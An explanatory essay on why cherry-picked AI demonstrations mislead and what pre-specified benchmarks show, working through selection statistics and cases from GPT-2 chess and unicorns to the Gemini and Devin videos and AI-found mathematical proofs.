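# Cherry-Picked Demonstrations and Pre-Specified Benchmarks as Evidence of What AI Can Do

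## What demonstrations and benchmarks can show

Claims about what an AI system can do usually rest on demonstrations or benchmarks. A run is one complete attempt at a task, such as one game or one answer. A demonstration is one run, or a few, that somebody shows as evidence. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which testers give to several systems to compare their scores. Demonstrations are easier to grasp, but the audience seldom knows how many other runs there were. A developer who publishes only the best of twenty results is cherry-picking, even if every detail of that result is true.

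*A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (Alexander, 2020) describes a small demonstration from January 2020, in which the blogger Scott Alexander played chess against GPT-2, a language model from the company OpenAI. A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text will continue. Alexander wondered whether one could play chess if the text were chess notation, and he suggested the idea to the writer Gwern Branwen, who had already trained GPT-2 on poetry and folk tunes. Branwen passed it to a collaborator, Shawn Presser, who trained the model on about three million records of games between strong players and had a playable version within a week. At each turn, the model received only the text of the moves so far, with no picture of the board, and produced the next move.

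Alexander, who plays chess about once every couple of years, played White and checkmated the model on move 26. The model's worst mistake was on move 13, when it put its queen where White's queen could take it. A commenter called ggreer suggested a plausible reason. In similar games that queen move often gives check to a king on its starting square, but Alexander had castled, and his queen now stood on that square. Three moves later Alexander gave away a rook.

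Alexander thought the program would not be much of a challenge for anyone better at chess than he was, and found it strange that something with no concept of space could play at all. He wrote "I still don't know" about how impressed to be that one program could write poems, compose music and play chess.

Two more games turned up in the comments. ggreer had checkmated the model in 29 moves, playing solidly without tricks. In the other game, ggreer had Black and was in a worse but not lost position when the cloud service reclaimed the machine running the model. It was half past one in the morning, so ggreer offered a draw and Presser accepted. The model's record was now two losses and a draw. Someone keen to promote it could have reported only the last game and said truthfully that GPT-2 had drawn with a human opponent from the better position.

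### Existence, rate and comparative claims

How much the missing games matter depends on what the reader wants to conclude. An existence claim is the claim that a system has done something at least once. Alexander's game is enough to establish that GPT-2, trained this way, could get through a whole game and win a rook on the way, provided the reader knows what help the model had. That existence claim would still be true if a hundred unreported games had gone badly.

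A single blunder, however, such as losing a queen, cannot show that language models are unable to play chess. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini reported that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model built to write English, played at roughly the level of skilled humans.

A rate claim is a claim about how often a system succeeds under stated conditions, so it needs a count of all the runs, including failures, and a description of the conditions. The three games supply very little of either. A program that won half its games would still lose two in a row a quarter of the time. The conditions also matter a great deal. A commenter with a rating of 2,000 to 2,100, a strong club player, tried a few games and found that the model played reasonably well in a standard opening, with only a mild disadvantage by move 12. After an eccentric first move, the game was "basically over" by moves 10 to 12. The model therefore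 has a success rate only for a particular mix of openings and opponents. Branwen suggested that Alexander had done well because he played badly, which led the model away from the kind of game it had trained on.

A comparative claim, that one system is better at something than another system or than people, needs results from both sides under the same conditions. Alexander made a comparison of this sort by accident. He first loaded the software wrongly, played an earlier test version that made random moves, and complained to Branwen that the project had failed. When he got the real model running, it moved threatened pieces to safety and captured pieces he had left undefended. He was sure it was better than the random player. Another commenter suspected that the model just replayed memorised openings and then moved more or less at random. When this commenter opened with deliberate nonsense,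 the model did not respond to an attack on its own queen.

These two impressions conflict, and a handful of informal games isn't enough to show which is right. Both players also knew what they were playing against, so they could easily have read skill, or a lack of it, into an ambiguous move. A proper test would require playing the model against the simpler program many times and tallying the results.

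### What surrounds a run, and why runs differ

A language model takes in text and puts out text. In Alexander's game, the harness did everything else. A harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that feeds a model information, gives it tools and carries out its actions. Presser's harness gave the model the moves so far, turned its answer into a move on a board, and discarded illegal moves.

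That filter helps more than it may seem to. One of Alexander's commenters compared it to the help they had just given their four-year-old daughter, who beat them at chess after they steered her away from illegal moves and offered her a few good ones to choose from. Noever, Ciolino and Kalin (2020), in *The Chess Transformer*, later trained a smaller version of GPT-2 on 2.8 million games. They reported that about 10% of its moves were illegal, and their playing interface filtered these out as well. These demonstrations still show that a system can play chess this way, but the claim that "GPT-2 plays chess" should name both GPT-2 and the program that enforces the rules.

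The same paper supports different kinds of claims. Noever and colleagues had their model write out games in batches of about 1,000, sampled at random. They displayed a few positions from well-known openings in these games, which show that the model can produce such openings. The share of illegal moves measures how often the model breaks the rules. Noever and colleagues left open whether the model played well, and invited people to play it and judge for themselves.

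Random sampling is also the main reason a language model's runs differ. The model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities. If the model gives a knight move 60% and a pawn move 30%, the same position will lead to the knight move in most games and the pawn move in many others. Each chosen move becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one, so two games that first differ on move 5 may have reached very different positions by move 15. Even if an operator turns off the random draw and always takes the most likely continuation, runs can still differ because the opponent, the wording of the input or the harness changes, or sometimes because the cloud service reclaims the machine.

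Anyone who wants a rate therefore has to run the system repeatedly and decide which runs count, what to do with an interrupted game and when to stop. A tester who makes these decisions after seeing the results can unintentionally favour the choices that make the system look better. The usual remedy is pre-registration, in which the tester writes down the plan and files a time-stamped record of it before running the test. A plan fixed before the results are known is called pre-specified.

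A commenter called honoredb came close to this under Alexander's post, proposing to match GPT-2 against a program that issues moves without seeing the opponent's replies, while a controller discards the illegal ones. If GPT-2 did better even after the standard openings had run out, it must be reacting to the position in some way. If it didn't, then the legality filter was "doing all the real work." honoredb named the opponent and said in advance what either outcome would mean, which is more than many published tests do, but didn't specify the number of games or how to treat unfinished ones. ggreer's late-night draw is a good reason to decide beforehand whether an unfinished game counts as half a point, counts as nothing, or is replayed.

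A benchmark's tasks and scoring rule are set before each new system is tested, so the developer can't pick only the tasks on which that system happened to do well. The developer can still choose how many times to run the benchmark and which score to report.

### Goodhart's law

Selection can mislead people when nobody has set out to deceive them. The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary economics.

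In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy to control inflation. There are several ways to count money, and each bank tended to pick the measure that had so far kept the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, recalled in his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997) that the measure a central bank had chosen almost always failed worst. His own estimate for Britain had lasted a couple of years. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he jokingly gave the name Goodhart's law to the idea that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once the authorities use it to control something.

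In the general form that matters for AI, Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people select or optimise for it. Goodhart's original remark was about the money supply. In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart’s law* (reposted in 2018), he describes it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The entry credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the wording that most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was writing about the auditing of British universities, in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997).

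Goodhart explained the British case mostly by changes in behaviour. Banks had begun to compete harder for deposits and bid up the interest they paid, until some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. This inflated the chosen measure. The way the measure was chosen could also have contributed, even if banks and borrowers had not changed their behaviour. If several measures fluctuate and an official picks the one that has looked steadiest so far, its steadiness is partly luck, and some of it is likely to disappear.

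Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, call this mechanism regressional Goodhart. It is one of four kinds they distinguish, and they warn that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. Their model of it is a single line:

$$M = G + \text{noise}$$

Here $G$ is what we care about and $M$ is what we can measure. Since high $G$ and high noise both raise $M$, an item with a very high $M$ probably has both. Selecting for high $M$ therefore favors both, and the selected items will on average have a $G$ lower than their $M$. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not ahead of the others in ability by as much as their height would suggest.

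The size of the gap is easy to work out in the simplest case. Let $G$ and the noise be independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_N^2$. Then the best guess for $G$, given a measured value $m$, is

$$E[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_N^2}\, m$$

When the noise varies as much as the true value does, we should expect half of an item's measured difference from the average to be real. If an item measures 10 points above average, we should expect its true value to be 5 points above average.

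How impressive a published result looks depends partly on how well the system typically does and partly on noise, meaning everything else that went into the result, such as a lucky draw, a weak opponent, or an opening that the model had seen thousands of times in training. Readers mostly see results that other people thought worth passing on, and people pass on the impressive ones. If the results come from many different systems, the most impressive one probably comes from a system that is better than average, though by less than it seems. Runs of a single system under the same conditions are a worse case, because typical performance is the same for all of them and picking the best run selects only for noise. How far that run stands above the typical one depends on how many runs there were to choose from.

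Alexander's chess game suffers less from cherry-picking than most demonstrations, because he published a game that the model lost. But in the same post, he introduces a sample of GPT-2's poetry by saying that "some of it was pretty good," which implies that the rest was not. One of his readers raised the same issue about another GPT-2 project, which imitated a Twitter account and whose makers described its output as "human-curated." The reader wanted to know how much bad output the human had gone through to find the good examples.

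*Embedded Agency* treats regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to beat, using Bayes' theorem. One starts with a prior estimate and adjusts it less the noisier the new result is. This works if one knows how noisy the results are and how many the reported one was chosen from, but selective reporting hides both.

The distribution of the noise also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, $M = G + \text{noise}$, and finds only a very weak effect when the noise is normally distributed. But if extreme values of the noise are common enough, and more common than extreme values of the goal, then among the very highest measurements a higher $M$ goes with a lower $G$. Flukes, scoring errors and undisclosed human help could plausibly produce such noise, in which case the most impressive results would tend to come from less capable systems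 than slightly less impressive ones.

People disagree about whether any of this should be called Goodhart's law. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of the four categories, leans towards reserving the term for failures beyond the ordinary error of an imperfect measure, which seems reasonable. Under either definition, a reader who mistakes the best run for the typical one will overestimate the system.

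Goodhart's law can also apply to fixed benchmarks. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* includes accuracy in standard machine-learning evaluations among the metrics the law affects. When developers keep whichever version of a model scored highest, or train with the test in mind, some of the rise in the score does not reflect a rise in ability.

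## Estimating how much selection lies behind one good result

In simple cases, we can work out exactly how easily a weak system produces something worth showing. Suppose a system succeeds at a task with probability $p$ on each run, and no run affects another. It fails once with probability $1-p$, and fails $N$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^N$. In every other case the developer has at least one success to publish:

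$$P(\text{at least one success in } N \text{ runs}) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

Benchmark reports call this pass@k, with $k$ for the number of runs.

A system that succeeds 5% of the time has a $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, chance of failing 20 times in a row, so about 64% of batches of 20 runs contain at least one success. It needs 14 runs for a better-than-even chance of at least one success, while a system that succeeds 1% of the time needs 69.

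Whether 69 runs is a lot depends on the task. Generating a paragraph of text takes seconds and costs almost nothing, so a developer could make 69 attempts without thinking of it as a search, but nobody casually repeats a run that takes a week and costs thousands of dollars. When a developer doesn't report the number of runs, the time and money one run takes are a rough guide to how many there could have been.

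### How selection weakens the evidence

Suppose a reader wants to know whether a system succeeds 50% of the time or only 5%. If the developer ran it once and would have published the result either way, a success is ten times as probable from the 50% system. After seeing a success, the reader should multiply their prior odds by this factor, the likelihood ratio. Even odds become ten to one, so the reader should now be 91% sure that this is the 50% system.

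Now suppose the developer ran the system 20 times and published a success. A system that succeeds 50% of the time would almost certainly produce at least one, and a system that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 64% chance. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.64, or about 1.6, which raises a 50% prior probability that the system is the better one to only 61%. The published result may be identical in both cases.

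| Runs behind the published success | Chance that a 5% system has one to show | Chance that a 50% system has one to show | Odds in favour of the 50% system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% | 10 to 1 |
| 5 | 23% | 97% | 4.3 to 1 |
| 10 | 40% | 99.9% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 20 | 64% | almost 100% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 100 | 99.4% | almost 100% | about 1 to 1 |

One success picked from 100 runs is useless for telling these two systems apart, but it still rules out a system that can never do the task.

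Developers rarely repeat the same run 20 times. After a failure they tend to reword the prompt (the text they give the model), add a hint or fix the harness, so $p$ may well rise as they go. If it does, it would be unfair to count the early failures against the final setup, because they came from setups the developer has abandoned. But the final success rate then depends on what the developer learned from those failures as well as on the system, and a newcomer with a fresh task won't have that knowledge.

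### Graded scores and the fall on a rerun

Many results come as a score and not as a simple success or failure. The best result from $N$ runs is called best-of-N, and its expected size has a standard formula if scores vary from run to run along a normal curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$E[\text{best of } N] = \mu + c_N\,\sigma, \qquad c_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, N\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz$$

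Here $\varphi(z)$ is the density of the standard normal curve at $z$, and $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that one run falls below $z$. Any of the $N$ runs could be the highest, which gives the factor $N$, and the other $N-1$ must all fall below it. The integral has no simple general solution, but numerical integration gives $c_{10} \approx 1.5$, $c_{100} \approx 2.5$ and $c_{1000} \approx 3.2$.

If a system's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 60 points and a standard deviation of 5, we should expect its best score to be about 68 in ten runs and between 72 and 73 in a hundred. Ten times as many runs add only about five points, so a reader who knows the standard deviation can correct most of the inflation in a graded score with only a rough estimate of the number of runs, $N$. If extreme scores are more common than in a normal distribution, the best score rises faster as $N$ grows.

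When somebody repeats a run that was published for its high score, the new score is usually lower. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which several bidders estimate the value of the same oil field and the bidder who overestimates it most tends to win. The size of the drop follows from the regressional Goodhart formula above. Let $r$ be the fraction in that formula, the share of total variance that comes from true differences.

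A rerun keeps the true value and draws fresh noise, which averages zero. If the published score was $m$ and the average is $\mu$, we should expect the rerun to score $\mu + r(m-\mu)$, so the expected fall is

$$(1-r)(m-\mu)$$

Suppose a developer tries 100 different prompts once each and publishes the best result. Some prompts suit the system better than others, so suppose also that the prompts' true average scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, and that noise between runs has a standard deviation of 3. Variances add, so the total standard deviation is $\sqrt{16+9}=5$, and the best of the 100 results should be about 2.5 standard deviations, or 12.5 points, above average. True differences between prompts account for 16/25, or 64%, of the variance, so a rerun of the published prompt should score about 8 points above average, 4.5 points below the published result. A reader who tries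 a prompt of their own should expect an average score, 12.5 points below the published result.

Rerunning the published example is thus a lenient test, because it keeps the benefit of the developer's choice of prompt. If the developer had instead run a single prompt 100 times, the results would differ only by chance, so $r$ would be zero and the expected gain of 7.5 points would disappear on a rerun.

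### What to infer when nobody gives the number of runs

These corrections need either the average result or the spread and $N$, which let readers estimate the average from the best result. A published demonstration usually includes neither the average nor the spread. Readers can sometimes estimate the spread by running the system themselves, but they cannot count the runs that somebody else threw away.

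Guessing at $N$ is of limited help. Suppose a reader comparing the 50% system with the 5% one thinks it equally likely that the developer made one run or 20. The 50% system would then have a success to show in 75% of cases (the average of 50% and 100%), and the 5% system in about 35% (the average of 5% and 64%). The likelihood ratio is about 2.2, much closer to the ratio of 1.6 for 20 runs than to the ratio of 10 for one. A weak system with a success to show has probably had many tries, so even a moderate suspicion of selection removes most of the value of the evidence.

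Economic theory suggests that readers should be even more suspicious. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed a seller who knows the quality of a product and can prove it at no cost. The seller can keep quiet but can't lie. Their argument, known as unraveling, applies quite directly to AI demonstrations.

Suppose developers' run counts are spread evenly from 1 to 100, and readers at first assume that a developer who doesn't publish a count made the average number, about 50. Everyone who made fewer than 50 runs then looks better by publishing. The developers who still haven't published made between 50 and 100 runs, about 75 on average, and once readers realise this, anyone below 75 gains by publishing too. This continues until only the developer with 100 runs has nothing to gain. Readers should therefore assume that a developer who doesn't publish a count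 made 100 runs.

In practice, many developers with nothing to hide don't publish a count, because the argument's assumptions often fail. For one thing, the count is hard to prove. Anyone can write "first try" under a sample, and an honest developer gains nothing by adding it if readers don't believe it.

Some developers have also never counted their runs. Suppose half of them haven't, and readers can't tell which half. Some silent developers are then hiding a count while others have none to report, so the unraveling stops early. If run counts are spread evenly up to 100, it stops at about 59. Developers who counted fewer runs than that publish their number, and those who counted more stay silent, along with those who never counted. The silent developers made about 59 runs on average. Silence from a company whose software logs every run should therefore be treated as stronger evidence of many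 runs than silence from a hobbyist, who may not have counted.

Probably the most important failure for AI launches is that audiences don't ask how many attempts a demonstration took. If viewers take the demonstration at face value, a developer loses nothing by omitting the number and may lose quite a lot by including it.

### GPT-2's unicorns

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), it noted above the best-known sample that the text had taken ten tries. The sample continues a two-sentence news story about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 added a biologist called Jorge Pérez, several quotations from him and a theory of the animals' origins. It also described the unicorns as "four-horned."

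OpenAI labelled its other samples the same way. Three were first tries, among them a battle scene with characters from *The Lord of the Rings*. A celebrity shoplifting story took two tries, and a homework essay on the American Civil War took five. An acceptance speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy and a rant against recycling took 25 each. Altogether, OpenAI showed eight samples from 70 attempts.

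If the unicorn story was the only good one in ten tries, the record favours a system that writes a good story 5% of the time over one that does so 50% of the time, by about 32 to 1. Without the count of tries, a reader who took the story as a single unselected run would have favoured the 50% system by 10 to 1. OpenAI didn't explain whether a "try" count meant that staff stopped at the first good sample or made a batch and picked the best. If they made a batch, several other samples may have been nearly as good.

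OpenAI also reported that about 50% of samples were "reasonable" on topics that came up often in the training data, and it warned that the model could do poorly on technical or obscure subjects. It didn't define "reasonable," but a reader could still tell roughly what to expect from a single attempt. In a footnote, OpenAI admitted to "some meta-cherry-picking," because its staff had also chosen by hand which samples to show. They believed the samples were "not too unrepresentative," but they didn't say how many prompts they had tried and left out. By the arithmetic above, choosing among prompts can matter more than the luck of individual runs.

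### The Gemini video

On December 6, 2023, Google introduced its Gemini model with a video in which a person talks, draws and performs small tricks in front of a camera while an AI voice comments immediately. BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reports that Google's staff had actually given Gemini still frames and typed prompts, not voice or video.

Google published many of the prompts on the day of the launch in *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a developer blog post by its creative director Alexander Chen. In the video, a hand silently makes a few gestures and Gemini identifies the game as rock, paper, scissors. The blog post shows that Gemini interpreted a single picture of the fist as someone knocking on a wooden door. It named the game when given all three pictures and the words "Hint: it's a game." For a trick with a ball under one of three cups, the staff first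 gave the model two worked examples of how to track the ball. Chen added that "it won't always get this challenge right," but gave no success rate.

The video also seems to show Gemini inventing a geography game when asked for an idea, but the BBC pointed out that the prompt had explained the rules and that the staff had then given examples of a right and a wrong answer.

Assembly's *Google Faces Backlash for Fabricating AI Interactivity* reports that Google's researchers also picked the best interactions and edited them together. But even a viewer who correctly guessed how many takes Google had discarded would have wrongly believed that Gemini could follow a live conversation, because the hints and still frames changed the task itself.

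Google disclosed some of this. According to the law firm Kelley Drye, the video opened with a notice that sequences had been shortened, and only viewers who clicked "more" could read in the description that delays had been reduced and answers shortened. TechCrunch acknowledged that the description linked to the blog post, but judged that the video misled viewers about the model's speed, its accuracy and how people interacted with it.

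Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video at a conference that month. Fortune (2023) quotes her as calling it "completely real," saying that the prompts and responses were real. That is a fair defence of the claim that Gemini produced those answers, but it doesn't support what most viewers took away, that Gemini could produce them by watching and listening.

The National Advertising Division, an American advertising watchdog, later opened an inquiry. Google agreed to unlist the standalone video but keep it viewable alongside the explanatory blog post, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024). The inquiry ended in September 2024, nine months after the launch, without a ruling on whether the video was misleading.

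### The Devin video

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition launched its AI system Devin. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Wu (2024) wrote that the company had given Devin real jobs from the freelancing site Upwork "and it could do those too!" A video showed Devin working through one of them.

The client had asked for detailed instructions for running existing computer-vision models on a rented Amazon server. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* reports that Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the request, which didn't mention the instructions, and told it to figure the job out. Devin ran the models and wrote a report. The video also showed it finding and fixing a bug, but the bug was in a file Devin had written. One researcher noticed the words "road damage" in the on-screen search box, a sign that Cognition had looked for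 a particular kind of job. 80 Level thought this was normal for promotional material. That is probably true, and it is a good reason not to infer a success rate from such material.

Carl Brown, the programmer who published the best-known criticism of the video, did the client's actual job himself. It took him 36 minutes, while Devin's failed attempt took six hours, according to ITPro's *The world's 'first AI software engineer' isn't living up to expectations*.

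Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), of the research company Answer.AI, kept a record of everything they tried with Devin, which a single video can't provide. Over a month, described in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, they gave it 20 tasks from their own work and counted three successes, 14 failures and three inconclusive results. The first task, copying data from one online service to another, went so well that it "felt like a glimpse into the future." Another early task also succeeded. If the team had stopped and published at that point, they would have reported a perfect record, honestly and without choosing among their results.

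Devin succeeded at three of Answer.AI's 20 tasks, a rate of 15%. At that rate, a developer who runs 20 tasks has a 96% chance of at least one success to film. The count is rough because the testers judged success themselves, without criteria fixed in advance, and one of the three successes was a research task whose code was not fully correct. Several failures involved a programming tool that Answer.AI uses heavily and that Devin couldn't handle, so another team might have seen a better rate.

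In Cognition's launch post, Wu had reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the problems in a random quarter of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, compared with 1.96% for the best earlier system. Those problems were different from Answer.AI's tasks, so it is partly luck that 13.86% is so close to 15%. Still, a customer who relied on that figure instead of the video would have expected roughly the success rate that Answer.AI found.

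### Disclosure at launches in 2026

The Gemini and Devin videos are now two to three years old, so they are poor evidence of what current systems can do. Disclosure has also changed, though unevenly, as two of Anthropic's launches show.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it included a time-lapse of the model playing *Pokémon FireRed* from start to finish. According to the caption, the model saw raw screenshots and had no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the state of the game. That caption gave viewers much more detail than Google put on screen in 2023. But unlike OpenAI with its unicorn story in 2019, Anthropic didn't give the number of attempts. It also introduced the comments from early customers as "a selection," without explaining who had selected them or from how many.

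The same announcement has a more informative result from drug design. Anthropic reported that nine of the 14 protein targets in a study had yielded strong candidates. Because Anthropic gave the total, readers can calculate the success rate, 64%, without guessing how many targets failed. However, Anthropic still chose the targets and decided what counted as a strong candidate.

Benchmark scores now come with more detail than demonstrations do. In the notes to its results table, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives each model's effort setting, explains which scores were obtained with safeguards on, and marks one robotics test as run internally. It refers readers to the system card, the long technical document that accompanies a model, for the rest of the method. Agentpedia's summary of the system card for the earlier Fable 5 lists one coding score as an average over five trials. Vellum gives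 a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points for a science benchmark in the launch of Fable 5.1, the version in between.

These details can change a score by more than the gap between rival models. R&D World reported that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, went from 74.6 to 82.7 on a test of command-line work when Anthropic switched to a different harness. Developers can also select among model variants before publishing a benchmark score, and readers can't learn this from a footnote about the harness.

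### Questions to put to a demonstration

An estimate of the number of runs should include those the developer made while adjusting the prompt, as well as those on other prompts and tasks that the developer tried and left out. A note such as "ten tries" under a sample covers only that sample. If the developer won't disclose the total, it is safest to assume as many runs as the developer could have made at little cost.

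The amount of selection behind a result depends partly on who chose what to show and whether they had already seen the results. A task that an outsider picked beforehand is much stronger evidence than one the developer picked afterwards. A customer's testimonial is selected twice, first by the customer, who decides what to report, and then by the company, which decides which customers to quote.

The effect of editing a demonstration depends on the claim it supports. Cutting out the waiting time is harmless if the claim is about the quality of the answers, but not if it is about conversation in real time. An uncut log is better evidence about the editing than a statement that the responses are real.

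To find out what help a system had, the most useful thing to ask for is the exact input. One input contained the hint about rock, paper, scissors, and Devin's left out the second half of the client's request. Help can also come from the harness, or from a person who steps in when the system gets stuck.

Anthropic's Pokémon caption mostly answers the last question, and the word "time-lapse" partly answers the one about editing, but the number of attempts is missing. The game usually takes a person more than 20 hours, so a hundred discarded attempts seem unlikely, but five seem plausible.

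## Deciding whether one success is enough for the claim

The best defence of demonstrations, and a sound one, is that the number of discarded attempts matters much less when the claim is only that a system can do something. If a sceptic says that no language model can prove a new theorem, one genuine proof refutes that.

Gwern Branwen, who had helped arrange the GPT-2 chess game, made a version of the argument about GPT-3 in 2020. He wrote that sampling from a model can prove "the presence of knowledge but not the absence." A bad answer is easier to explain away than a good one, because GPT-3 might fail if someone worded the prompt badly, gave it too few examples or chose poor sampling settings. It had also learned to imitate all sorts of writing, including the foolish kind, so a foolish answer could be a faithful imitation.

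Luck or the operator's own knowledge can explain some correct answers, though. Random guessing gets a yes-or-no question right half the time, so one correct "yes" proves nothing. The operator may also have supplied the knowledge, since someone who generates 20 answers and shows the correct one had to know which one was correct. Branwen's argument works best when success by luck is very unlikely and a checker can recognise the success without already having the answer.

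Tests for dangerous abilities rely on the same asymmetry. If a company wants to show that its model can't break into a bank's network, the model's average performance is a poor guide, because an attacker can keep trying until something works. A model that succeeds in 2% of runs has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 200. Testers therefore look for the best performance they can get, by improving the prompt, adding tools, allowing many attempts and sometimes training the model further on the task. Reporting only the best run in an advertisement exaggerates what a customer will get, but it is the cautious choice in a safety test, at least for attacks where failed attempts take little effort or risk and success is obvious.

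### Navier–Stokes

Mathematical proofs can be checked unusually well. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a computer verifies every logical step. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as stated in Lean is true, regardless of who or what produced the proof or how many attempts failed.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a Lean-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for moving fluids can break down. The proof establishes that they can, because a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can develop speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes Navier–Stokes as one of six remaining problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each.

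OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents were copies of an unreleased model and could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send each other messages. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

One solution is enough for the existence claim, but one out of six isn't a success rate for the open Millennium problems, because the other five never got an attempt comparable to the one on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI had started its agents on all six and a few other problems. After the agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, OpenAI judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target and moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems.

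The cost is also hard to estimate. Executives put it in the "millions of dollars," according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) while solving Navier–Stokes, out of about 300 billion across all the problems. The cost per success should include at least some of the other 170 billion, which the agents used on the failures and the Euler solution.

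The claim "10,000 agents solved it in 88 hours" also leaves out that OpenAI's staff helped steer the agents. They asked some groups of agents for a proof and others for a disproof, and encouraged them to try different approaches. They also gave the agents the Euler solution, and used a coding tool to collect each group's most useful insights and pass them on. According to OpenAI, these insights came from the agents, so the staff mostly managed the work rather than doing the mathematics.

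OpenAI began its attempt after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. It later traced the rumour to Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had solved a different version of the Euler problem. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen this work before it became public, but could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. The resulting dispute is about credit and does not affect whether the theorem is true.

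OpenAI disclosed more about this search than companies usually do. The mathematician Terence Tao complained in his 2026 lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI* that evidence about AI in mathematics suffers from severe reporting bias. "Successes are announced and failures are not," he said, and the number of attempts, the computing cost and the amount of human help often go undisclosed. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in August 2026, its researcher Noam Brown added that "yes we did try other major problems without success." His remark, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, doesn't include the number of problems OpenAI failed to solve.

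### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, some famous and many obscure. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. "Open" means roughly that at least one professional looked for a published solution online and didn't find one.

In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open problems, but it had found the solutions in published papers. Finding forgotten papers is useful, and the result supported an existence claim about GPT-5's ability to search the literature, but not about its ability to solve open problems.

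The attention brought many more attempts. Scientific American reported that AI tools helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved over the following months, mostly by literature search. In at least two cases, a model constructed an original proof with little human input. In January 2026, Tao described problem 728 as solved "more or less autonomously" after some feedback on a first attempt, though similar results had already been proved by similar methods.

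Tao warned that nobody could tell from the announcements how often such attempts worked, because people rarely report failures. He estimated that one to two percent of the open Erdős problems were simple enough for the AI tools of the time to solve with minimal help, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*.

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), from a team led by Google DeepMind, gives a fuller record. The team ran a mathematics agent called Aletheia on all 700 Erdős problems then marked open. Aletheia's own checking step left 212 answers that might be correct. Mathematicians could give a clear verdict on 200 of them and found 137 fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but 50 of those solved a version of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended, often a trivial one. Of the remaining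 13, the team found that eight already had solutions in the literature, while five seemed to be new.

The success rate is therefore 9%, 1.9% or 0.7%, depending on whether one counts technically correct answers, answers to the intended question or apparently new answers. At one stage the team had nine apparently new answers, but it dropped four as it searched the literature and consulted outside experts. The team judged none of the remaining five substantial enough for a research paper.

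Feng and colleagues also point out that Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Someone who knows the field has to decide whether that statement is the question Erdős meant and whether the answer is new.

These modest figures are for the tools of December 2025. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous Erdős problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom had criticised people who treated his whole list as a test of AI, because many of the problems were easy or neglected. He and a co-author described this solution and two later ones as a "watershed moment."

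In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) objected that announced solutions are "a numerator without a denominator," and they built a test to find out how common such results were. Bloom chose 68 conjectures in advance from among the hardest and most interesting still open in August 2026. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and no human help, and had to write its proof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and four other models solved none.

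Tao's one to two percent and Astra's 3% are similar figures for very different sets of problems. Tao's estimate covered the easiest part of a list full of neglected problems, while Bloom had picked conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The 3% may also understate Astra's mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument but exhaust its budget while translating it into Lean.

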